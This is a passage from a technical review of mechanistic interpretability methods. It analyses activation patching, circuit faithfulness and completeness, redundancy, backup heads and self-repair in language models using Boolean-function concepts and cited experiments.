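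Tal proved that when small groups of features affect a continuous output, single features must also affect it at some input. If k non-overlapping groups of at most ℓ features each move the output by at least c, with ℓ between 2 and log k, then at some input the single-feature effects add up to at least a constant times c · k^(1/ℓ). The proof compares two random walks that switch on features, one starting from the original input and the other from an input where one group has already changed. If single changes had little effect everywhere, the outputs of the two walks would stay different. But after enough steps, the walks often end at indistinguishable inputs, so their outputs can't stay different.

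This guarantee is much weaker for larger groups. For 10,000 non-overlapping pairs that each move a probability from 0 to 1, the factor k^(1/ℓ) is 100, so single changes must have large effects at some input. For 10,000 such groups of ten, the factor is only about 2.5.

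## Activation patching read as a probe of a Boolean function

Activation patching turns a language model into a Boolean function that depends on the researcher's choice of two prompts. The model shows the behaviour under study on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted prompt. For example, the clean prompt could be "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in". Each component's value is saved from both runs. We write 1 if a component holds its clean value and 0 if it holds its corrupted value, and the output is on if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". With n components there are 2^n mixtures of clean and corrupted values. The model produces an output for every mixture, so the function is total and the theorems of the previous section apply to it.

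The output is on when every component is clean and off when every component is corrupted. Noising a component puts its corrupted value into the clean run, which switches off one feature of the all-on input. Denoising a component puts its clean value into the corrupted run, which switches on one feature of the all-off input. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also describes noising as starting with every component at 1 and denoising as starting with every component at 0. We can infer that noising each component in turn measures the sensitivity s(f,x) at the all-on input, and that denoising each in turn measures it at the all-off input.

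### AND, OR and the direction of the patch

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two directions on a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed a component C, and only C is connected to the output. Patching C itself changes the output in either direction. For A and B, the result depends on how C combines them:

1. C = A AND B, noising. Both start at 1. Corrupting A gives 0 AND 1 = 0, so the output flips, and corrupting B does the same. The researcher finds both.
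2. C = A AND B, denoising. Both start at 0. Restoring A gives 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing changes, and the same goes for B. The researcher finds neither.
3. C = A OR B, noising. Corrupting A gives 0 OR 1 = 1, because B keeps the output on. The researcher finds neither.
4. C = A OR B, denoising. Restoring A gives 1 OR 0 = 1, so the output returns. The researcher finds both.

An earlier forum post, *how to think about activation patching*, makes the same point about denoising.

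Whether two components, A and B, form an AND or an OR can depend on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Suppose the model always prefers either "Rome" or "Paris", and prefers "Rome" only if A and B both hold their Colosseum values. Then it prefers "Paris" if at least one holds its Louvre value, so the same components form an AND for "Rome" and an OR for "Paris".

Patching in both directions therefore recovers a plain AND or a plain OR, but it can still miss components when a function mixes the two:

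| Function | Noising one component reveals | Denoising one component reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | A and B | nothing |
| A OR B | nothing | A and B |
| x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4), the lender's rule | x1 | nothing |
| (A AND B) OR (C AND D) | nothing | nothing |

In the last row, the output depends on all four components, but no single patch in either direction changes it. If the function is monotone, noising reveals the components that belong to every certificate for the clean answer, and denoising reveals those that form a certificate alone. Here the smallest certificates are {A, B} and {C, D}, so no component meets either condition.

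Trained models can show the OR pattern. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested whether features that a second network extracts from a model's internal values drive the predictions of a small classifier that reads those values. For hypernymy, the relation of "animal" to "dog", adding the features often produced the prediction, but removing them rarely destroyed it. The paper attributes this to many features encoding the relation redundantly. The effects were strong in only one of the three models, Llama 3.1.

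### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these blind spots to a debate in philosophy. Under the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Noising a component tests for this kind of dependence, so it shares the theory's known problems.

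Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if either one of them had not thrown, so its breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. As a Boolean function, it is an OR with both features on.

In preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Mueller's examples from language models are backup heads, which take over a job when the usual heads are disabled. Mueller expects a search over single components to find the first cause and miss the backup. With a yes/no output, the search would miss both, because the backup keeps the output on. It can find the first cause only if the output is measured on a continuous scale and the backup restores only part of the effect.

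An outcome also need not depend on everything its causes depend on. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. A researcher who keeps only components that change the final output would leave out the boulder and couldn't explain why the hiker ducked.

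Mueller gives an example of this from Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activity as the target instead of the model's output. This revealed the features it is built from. Features for particular numbers feed into features for lists of numbers, which feed into features for increasing sequences.

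Dependence does pass along a chain if the middle step is a bottleneck, meaning that every route from the first step to the last goes through it and the first step can set it to any of its values. Mueller expects few bottlenecks among single heads or neurons, because many routes lead around each one.

Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even in a search over thousands, because the losses may not be random. If models encode some kinds of behaviour redundantly more often than others, a method that misses redundant causes will systematically hide those kinds.

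Another objection is that networks are continuous, so even a redundant component should have some visible effect. Mueller agrees that partial causes are easier to handle on a continuous scale, but notes that effects can saturate and that researchers usually apply a threshold and discard whatever falls below it. Suppose two neurons each add 6 to the input of a logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the input is −3 without them. The output is about 0.05 with neither neuron, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with both. Removing one neuron when both are present lowers the output by 0.05, and removing both lowers it by 0.95. A researcher who tests them one at a time and keeps only components with an effect above 0.1 would discard both.

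Mueller recommends patching in both directions and searching over sets of components, using greedy methods when there are too many sets to test. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect of its own.

Later experiments come closer. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of their six neurons for vowels after "an". Removing all six shifted the next-word probabilities by 4.56. Keeping only the strongest neuron reduced the shift to 0.68, and keeping one more reduced it to 0.07. The group also worked without its strongest neuron, as the first section reported. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 chosen neurons switched a model's answer, Yavuz found non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each switch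 it when patched. The model's new answer has several sufficient causes in those cases, but its original answer may not have had several.

### The indirect-object task

Much of the work on circuits uses a single task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the language model GPT-2 unfinished sentences in which one person gives something to another. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the giver. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

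Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect which name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers knocked out a head by replacing its value with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names and so have no single right answer.

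They judged the circuit by three criteria. The first is faithfulness, which means the circuit should perform like the whole model when everything outside it is knocked out. Their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still omit an alternative mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits and joins their results with an OR. Each circuit is faithful, but an explanation that names only one omits half of the mechanism. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires that for every part K of a circuit, the circuit without K performs like the whole model without K. The first circuit fails this test when K is the entire circuit, because removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still performs well using the second one.

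The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. When Wang and colleagues chose K at random or knocked out a whole group of similar heads, the gap between the circuit and the model stayed small. They then searched greedily for the largest gap, adding one head to K at a time, and found one of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore far from complete, although random sampling had suggested otherwise.

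The third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to matter after *some* set of other heads has been knocked out. A redundant head can meet this criterion, even though it would fail a test that knocked out one head at a time in the intact model. Every head passed, but knocking out some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

### Which gates a search recovers

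*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes incomplete circuits to OR gates. The paper classifies the connections in a circuit by how the signals from several sending components combine at one receiver. An AND gate needs all of its senders, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. In the paper's toy example of an ADDER, two heads send 1 and 1.5, so the receiver gets 2.5 from both, 1 or 1.5 from one, and 0 from neither. Corrupting either head (noising) or restoring it (denoising) changes the total, so both methods detect each head.

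Chen and colleagues compare three kinds of method for finding circuits:

- Greedy search tests connections one after another and permanently removes those that make little difference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the output and works backwards in this way.
- Linear estimation uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others stay in place.
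- Learned masks adjust a weight on every connection at once until a small set of connections reproduces the output.

All three recover every connection of an ADDER gate in either direction. They differ on the other two gates:

| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | all | one | one | all |
| Linear estimation | all | none | none | all |
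| Learned masks | all | one | one | all |

Greedy noising finds only one connection of an OR because it doesn't undo its earlier removals. Corrupting A doesn't change the output while B is still clean, so the method leaves A corrupted. Corrupting B then flips the output, so the method keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A.

For a monotone function, we can describe the results of greedy search in terms of certificates and blocks, although Chen and colleagues don't do so. Greedy noising ends with a minimal certificate for the clean answer, which is a set that keeps the output on when its members are on and everything else is off, but fails to if any member is turned off. Greedy denoising ends with a minimal sensitive block at the all-clean input, which is a set that keeps the output off when its members are off and everything else is on, but fails to if any member is restored.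 A function can have many of both, and the order of the search determines which one the researcher finds.

This fits the variation that Chen and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. They produced 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed, both for noising alone and for noising and denoising combined. With circuits of 1,000 connections for the indirect-object task, pairs differed more under noising alone with every method: on about 90 more connections with learned masks, 22 more with greedy search and 5 more with linear estimation. Linear estimation leaves out OR connections, so its circuits can't differ in which ones they include.

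Running a search in both directions also lets Chen and colleagues label each connection as AND if only noising detects it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. To test the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same receiver and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, repeating this 30 times per receiver. Removing one AND connection had about the same effect as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one.

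The OR result partly follows from the labelling, since a connection gets that label only if noising didn't detect it. The contrast between AND and ADDER is better evidence, because noising detects both and the labels don't determine what happens when a second connection is also removed. The roles of the heads also support the labels. OR connections into a receiver almost always came from heads with the same role, while AND connections usually came from heads with different roles.

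However, the theory assumes that each receiver feeds the output directly. The greedy search can be run on (A AND B) OR (C AND D) again, in the order A, B, C, D. Noising leaves A and B corrupted, because C and D keep the output on, and returns {C, D}. Denoising restores A without effect, detects B, restores C without effect and detects D, so it returns {B, D}. The combined circuit, {B, C, D}, misses A, and the rule labels B as OR, C as AND and D as ADDER, although the four components play equivalent roles.

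The number of gates of each type found in a circuit also depends on the search method, not only on the model. In the same model and tasks, greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while learned masks found mostly ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues attribute the learned-mask result to scoring each connection by its own effect, because the members of an AND or OR gate have to share the effect of the whole gate.

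### When a faithful circuit is a certificate

A claim that a circuit suffices for a behaviour can be read as a claim that its components form a certificate, meaning that when they are clean, the output stays on regardless of which other components are corrupted. A faithfulness test checks only the case in which all the others are corrupted. If the circuit contains 26 of a model's 144 heads, the other 118 can be clean or corrupted in about 3 × 10^35 combinations.

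If the function is monotone, this one case is enough, because every other case comes from switching components back on, which can't turn the output off (see the section on certificates).

*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version for features with many ordered values. If a monotone classifier gives the same class at the lowest and highest settings of the free features, it gives that class at every setting in between. For a circuit, the highest setting is the clean run, where the output is on by definition, so only the lowest needs testing.

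If f is not monotone, a circuit can pass the faithfulness test without being a certificate. Suppose f = (a OR b) AND (NOT c OR d). The output is on when all four components are clean and off when all are corrupted. If we keep only a clean, the first bracket is on because a is on, and the second is on because c is off, so the circuit {a} passes the test. But if we then switch c back on and leave d off, the second bracket and the output both turn off. Since a is still clean, {a} is not a certificate. The smallest certificates are {a, d} and {b, d}.

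The second bracket matches the hiker example, with c as the boulder and d as the ducking. The faithfulness test removes both at once, so it never covers the case in which the boulder comes and the hiker doesn't duck. The "faithful" circuit leaves out d, even though d is the only component whose corruption flips the output of an otherwise clean model.

Real models contain components like c. Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the right name, and the next section returns to such counterweights. Yavuz had to allow for the same possibility when looking for minimal groups of neurons. The original check removed one neuron at a time, and Yavuz replaced it with a test of every smaller subset because the effects need not be monotone. (A later section covers methods that give circuits formal guarantees.)

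Completeness, as Wang and colleagues define it, is a stronger requirement than being a certificate. It compares two runs for every part K of the circuit. In both runs, K is off and the rest of the circuit is on, but everything outside the circuit is corrupted in one and clean in the other. If the function is monotone and the two runs agree for every K, all the settings in between agree as well, so nothing outside the circuit affects the output under any setting of the circuit. A complete circuit therefore contains every component that affects the output in at least one setting, which can be far more components than it takes to produce the clean answer.

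Chen and colleagues use a weaker version of completeness, in which removing the whole circuit should break the behaviour. This checks whether the circuit is a sensitive block, and a circuit with parts missing can pass. For A AND B, the circuit {A} passes because the model fails without A, although B matters just as much.

The duality between certificates and sensitive blocks limits how different two circuits can be. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, of which only 96 are shared. Each circuit gave the right name on every example with all other connections set to zero, and removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to chance. If the function is monotone, the second circuit must depend on at least some of the shared connections, because the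 model without the first circuit failed even though it still had the second circuit's other 1,193 connections. If the two circuits had shared no connections, that model would have failed with the second circuit intact, which would have proved that the function is not monotone.

### Components that recompute

So far we have treated every component as holding one of two saved values. An actual patching run fixes only the patched components at saved values, and downstream components recompute their values from their inputs.

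This changes how noising and denoising relate to each other. Consider a chain in which B copies A and the output copies B. Corrupting A in the clean run also corrupts B, which recomputes from A, so the output flips. Corrupting B alone flips it too, so the chain looks like A AND B under noising. Restoring A in the corrupted run also restores B, so the clean output returns. Restoring B alone has the same effect, so the chain looks like A OR B under denoising.

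Noising and denoising therefore probe two different functions here, rather than one function at two inputs. In noising, 1 means "left to compute" and 0 means "held at the corrupted value". In denoising, 0 means "left to compute" and 1 means "held at the clean value". Each rule defines a total Boolean function, so the theorems apply to each separately, but a researcher can't combine a sensitivity measured on one function with a certificate found on the other. The problem doesn't arise if none of the tested components feeds another, as with heads in the same layer.

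In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, noising detects the words "Nobel" and "Peace", the head that copies "Nobel", and the neuron that responds to the combination. Denoising only that neuron restores the prediction "Prize", because its saved value already includes the results of the earlier steps.

Recomputation also helps explain why estimates of circuit size differ so much for the indirect-object task. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential heads in GPT-2 small. For each subset, they copied in the heads' values at the last word from a second prompt with a different right answer. They counted the subset as sufficient if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer on more than 90% of 2,048 prompt pairs. A set of three heads was sufficient, but no single head or pair from the model's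 144 heads was.

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. The three heads received values saved from a run in which every earlier component worked normally, whereas the 26 had to compute their own with all other heads knocked out. The two studies also used different prompts and measures of success, so having to recompute values may not explain the whole difference.

Path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone, can separate some of these cases. In the Nobel example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring "Prize" back in the corrupted run. In the clean run, with all other connections corrupted, those two connections and the one from the head to the neuron must all stay clean to preserve "Prize".

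## What experiments on components show about redundancy in trained networks

In theory, a network can respond very differently to changes made together than to the same changes made one at a time. To measure this difference in trained networks, researchers have to test groups of changes. Yavuz ran the most thorough test, choosing 12 neurons at a time and patching all 4,096 of their subsets.

### All the subsets of 12 neurons

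The company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a large language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This demonstration led Yavuz to study how many neurons in such a group are necessary. The study's questions take two steps to answer. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar.

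For each question, Yavuz replaced the chosen neurons' values at the end of the prompt with their values on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer flips when the margin, here the logit of "Scar" minus that of "Simba", falls below zero. The test covered 32 cases in which one of three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, had answered correctly. Patching all 12 chosen neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases, while patching 12 random neurons flipped it in none.

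| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 11 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
| All 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Size of the smallest flipping group, case by case | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | |
| One neuron is enough | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Two flipping groups with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 |

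The 12 neurons together flipped the answer in all 28 cases. One neuron was enough in 8 cases, and one or two were enough in 14, but 13 cases took at least four. An auditor who tested every group of up to three of these neurons would therefore have seen no flip in almost half of the cases.

The block sensitivity among the 12 neurons is at least 2 in the 17 cases with two separate flipping groups, and exactly 1 in the other 11. In those 17 cases, the redundancy is in how the new answer, "Simba", can be produced, since changing either group is enough. To guarantee "Scar", at least one neuron from each group has to keep its value, so a certificate needs at least two of the 12.

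Yavuz identified the separate groups by their margins and did not check them by letting the model write out its answer. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen, Yavuz did check four groups of four neurons this way. All four groups produced "Simba" and contained the same two neurons.

### Votes to spare

In 20 of the 28 cases, no single neuron flips the answer, most likely because the neurons' effects roughly add up and the model starts with a margin too large for one neuron to overcome. Yavuz compared the effect of every subset of neurons with the sum of its members' separate effects. In the median case, a straight line explained 90% of the variation for Qwen, 89% for Llama and 84% for Gemma. The slopes were around 0.8, so a subset typically moved the margin about a fifth less than the sum predicts. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons departed from additivity by more than Yavuz's threshold, though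 numerical noise of up to half a logit could have hidden smaller interactions.

When components' effects add up and the answer changes only past a threshold, the components act like voters in a weighted vote. If there are more votes than needed, removing any one of them can leave the answer unchanged, so testing components one at a time can miss them all. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.6. If the model starts with a margin of 2, any four neurons flip the answer, and the 12 contain three separate groups of four. If it starts with a margin of 4, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but the neurons look redundant in the first and indispensable as a group in the second.

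Yavuz's data fit this pattern. Among the 28 cases, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had separate flipping groups, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This result is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results. The questions with small margins may also differ from the rest in other ways.

A graded readout, such as the margin, can reveal neurons that a flip criterion misses. In the illustration, none of the 12 single-neuron tests would flip the answer, but each would lower the margin by 0.6. Yavuz used such measurements to choose the neurons. Six had the strongest measured effects on the margin, and the other six came next in a ranking by estimated effect. When effects are additive, an auditor can also predict which groups of neurons will flip the answer by checking whether their summed individual effects exceed the margin.

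But the neurons were chosen for their individual effects, so the good fit shows an additive pattern only among neurons that have some effect by themselves. Two neurons that matter only in combination, like the pairs in Rubinstein's function, would have shown no effect when tested singly and would have been unlikely to be among the 12.

### Two ways to remove the same neurons

Yavuz's first study, on two-option questions about capital cities, shows that a graded effect can also mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

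When Yavuz set the neurons to zero, the group passed every usual check. Zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effects of the chosen neurons were almost perfectly additive, and the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions. Zeroing the group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. The group seemed to contain redundancy as well, because for eight of the ten questions, Yavuz found two separate subsets that each had at least half of the full group's effect.

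All of this concerns the nearly constant signal from the first section. Across questions, the neurons' values typically differed from their average by about 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53. Zeroing the values tests whether the answer depends on the signal at all, while resampling, which replaces them with values from other inputs, tests whether it depends on the signal's information about the particular question.

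Resampling gave a different result for the two-step questions. When Yavuz patched the 12 neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin typically fell by between 85% and 92%. The neurons' values therefore do depend on the question, and part of the shift from "Scar" to "Simba" comes from disrupting the right answer, which values from almost any other question would do.

### Backup heads and counterweights

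A graded readout can still understate a component's contribution if later components compensate for its removal. Wang and colleagues found an early example in 2022, the backup heads in the indirect-object task.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters that was completing factual statements. When they replaced a whole attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the leading answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that answer's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause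 of the redundancy in their model.

Such compensation is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads on ordinary text. They compared the amount a head adds directly to the logit of the correct next word with the drop in that logit when they replaced the head's output. If the head adds 0.5 and the logit drops by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

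Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and noisy. For the same head, it varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction. Part of the self-repair came from normalisation, the step that rescales the model's internal values before the output. Removing a head often shrinks those values, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that is left. They estimate very roughly that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Much of the rest came from a few neurons in the last layer, which differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

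Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for a removed component were already pushing against it in the intact model, and that removing it merely releases this opposition. They call such components counterweights.

Their experiments use statements that a model has to judge true or false, each paired with a statement of the opposite kind that differs only in the claimed fact. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two "core" neurons carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, the researchers varied their signal along a scale called the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core keeps its own value, at λ = −1 it takes its value from the paired statement, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between the two. At each dose they measured how much another unit r contributes to the right verdict, and found approximately

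E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

own_r is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ_r is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. Suppose own_r = 1 and γ_r = −3. With the core intact, the unit lowers the margin by 2. With the core's signal removed, at λ = 0, it raises the margin by 1. Someone who compared only those two states would think a backup had switched on, although the unit had followed the same rule throughout.

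A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the core's signal had weakened enough, and then rise. To check whether the units behaved this way, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested doses of ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new values with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. They acknowledge that this shows the response is smooth, and that other smooth curves might fit just as well.

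Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Some of the noise in earlier work may also arise because setting a neuron to zero gives very different doses on different prompts. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, and each change of 1 in the neuron's value changes the dose by 1. Setting the neuron to zero therefore gives λ = −2, twice the dose from swapping in the opposite statement's value. If the two values are 2.2 and 1.8, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −10.

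The evidence for the law is narrower than the evidence for self-repair. It comes mostly from one task with a one-word verdict, and the law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, beyond which the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of its share is larger, but comes from different models and ordinary text. Neither result shows how much self-repair in general comes from counterweights.

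A counterweight is less of a problem for an auditor than a true backup. Suppose a core component adds 5 to the margin directly, and a counterweight subtracts 2 while the core is active. Removing the core then lowers the margin by 3, which understates the core's direct contribution but still reveals it. With a perfect backup, removing the core would have no effect. However, removing the counterweight raises the margin, so the function isn't monotone and a single run can't verify a certificate.

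### Removing several components together

To distinguish surplus, backup and shared damage, one can divide the effect of removing several components together by the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The ratio is 1 if the effects add up. When two features are both on, it is ½ if the output is their AND, and infinite if the output is their OR, because removing either one alone then has no effect. A ratio above 1 means that single removals understate the group's effect.

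*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) measured this ratio in Geneformer, a transformer that reads the activity of genes in a cell. A second network broke the model's internal values into more interpretable parts, called features. Kendiukhov removed each of the 4,065 active features in one layer and found about 1.4 million sizeable effects on features in three later layers. An earlier study had traced only 30 features, chosen because their biological role was known. Choosing features that way would have missed 8 of the 20 most connected ones, because those 8 have no known role.

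On average, the joint effect of removing features was 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects for pairs and 0.59 times for triplets. If the three features in a triplet were equally strong, removing the second would add about half as much damage as removing the first, and removing the third would add about 0.3 times as much as the first. The joint effect exceeded the sum in 7 of 5,000 measured effects, although the paper reports no such synergy.

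Kendiukhov calls this pattern redundancy and concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once. The measurements don't support that conclusion, because a gate that needs two features has a ratio of ½, well within the range that Kendiukhov classes as redundant. Ratios above 1 were nearly absent, which counts against one feature covering for another. So Geneformer's features, as far as Kendiukhov tested them, are not redundant in the sense that matters for single-change probes. However, only the single removals were exhaustive. Kendiukhov tested only eight triplets, seven of which combined features from the same biological process, while one layer alone has about 11 billion possible triplets.

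*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower ratio for components that make language models state high confidence in wrong answers. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, removing the top ten components one at a time reduced the paper's measure of confidence by a total of 20.3. Removing all ten together reduced it by only 8.5, a ratio of 0.42. The measure started at about 10, so the separate reductions added up to about twice its starting value.

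In the same study, several early feed-forward layers in a Llama model ranked high by estimated importance, but removing any one of them had no effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these layers merely pass the signal on and don't drive the behaviour. They may be right, but single removals can't establish this, because layers that can substitute for one another would give the same result. Removing the layers together, with the other components in place, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

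*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a small 12-layer language model in which a quarter of the feed-forward units explicitly compute "A and B" or "A and not B". Removing these logical units from each layer separately raised the prediction error by a total of about 3.5, summed over the layers. Removing them from all layers at once raised it by 5.16, about 1.5 times as much. The first layer accounted for 2.23 of the summed increase, and the units in the other layers had little effect unless they were removed together.

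Oskin found that removing single units had almost no effect. One unit in the first layer separates common function words, such as "the", from content words, and removing it changed the prediction error by less than 0.001. Many units contribute to this distinction, each with its own weight, and together they define a direction in the layer's output. Removing that direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. In the same test for a unit that detects sentence boundaries, the factor was 228. Oskin concludes that researchers should test directions, because testing units understates their importance.

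This result also shows that a probe's findings depend heavily on what the auditor counts as a feature. If each unit is a feature, many features contribute to the distinction and none is decisive. If the direction is one feature, a single change is enough to find it, but the auditor has to know which direction to test. Oskin could read the direction off a unit that was designed to be legible, but the units of an ordinary network are much harder to read.

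### Several circuits for one task

If several sets of components can each produce a behaviour, a researcher who stops searching at the first set will present it as the explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. When they ran every possible part of this network by itself, 85 parts computed XOR without error. On average, the neurons in each of these parts could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

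These counts overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues didn't require the circuits to be minimal, so a working circuit with a harmless connection added counted as another circuit. The number of working circuits also fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a very large number of tasks, so counts from a network that learned only XOR may be a poor guide to language models.

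Chen and colleagues, whose two nearly separate GPT-2 circuits for the indirect-object task appeared in the previous section, also ran their search 20 times, each time penalising connections that earlier circuits had used. Nearly all of the resulting circuits gave the right name almost every time. The circuits had 929 connections on average, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20.

The 11 connections that the circuits share can do most of the task by themselves, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core. With every other connection set to zero, the model still gave the right name in over 90% of examples, and with just three of the 11 left it did so in 87%. When the researchers banned these three, the search no longer found an accurate circuit for the whole task, but it did find accurate ones after they split the task into its two sentence patterns,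 which differ in the order of the names.

In the intact model, the same three connections behave like a majority vote of three:

| Connections removed from the full model | Right name preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing any one of the three connections has no detectable effect, but removing any two makes the model do worse than guessing between the two names, so every pair is a sensitive block. This is surprising because the three connections form one path, from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output, and a single cut should break it.

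The circuit a greedy search finds also depends on the order in which it visits components, as in the previous section's example. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order of the heads within each layer, the search found circuits of about 353 connections each, but only 174 connections were common to every run.

Another concern is whether a circuit belongs to its task at all. A component may be necessary for a task only because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 examples per task. For each example they kept the top 10% of units by estimated importance, and a unit joined the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) and once with single neurons:

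| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of components were stable from one example to the next, but removing the circuit for a task such as addition damaged an unrelated task about as much as it damaged addition. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples of that task.

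The neuron results may be right despite the low overlap between examples. In the address function, seven features settle each decision, but which seven depends on the input, so a list that holds for most inputs leaves out nearly all of the data features. Similarly, Yavuz's groups had nearly the same effects when the question was rephrased, but much weaker effects on other questions.

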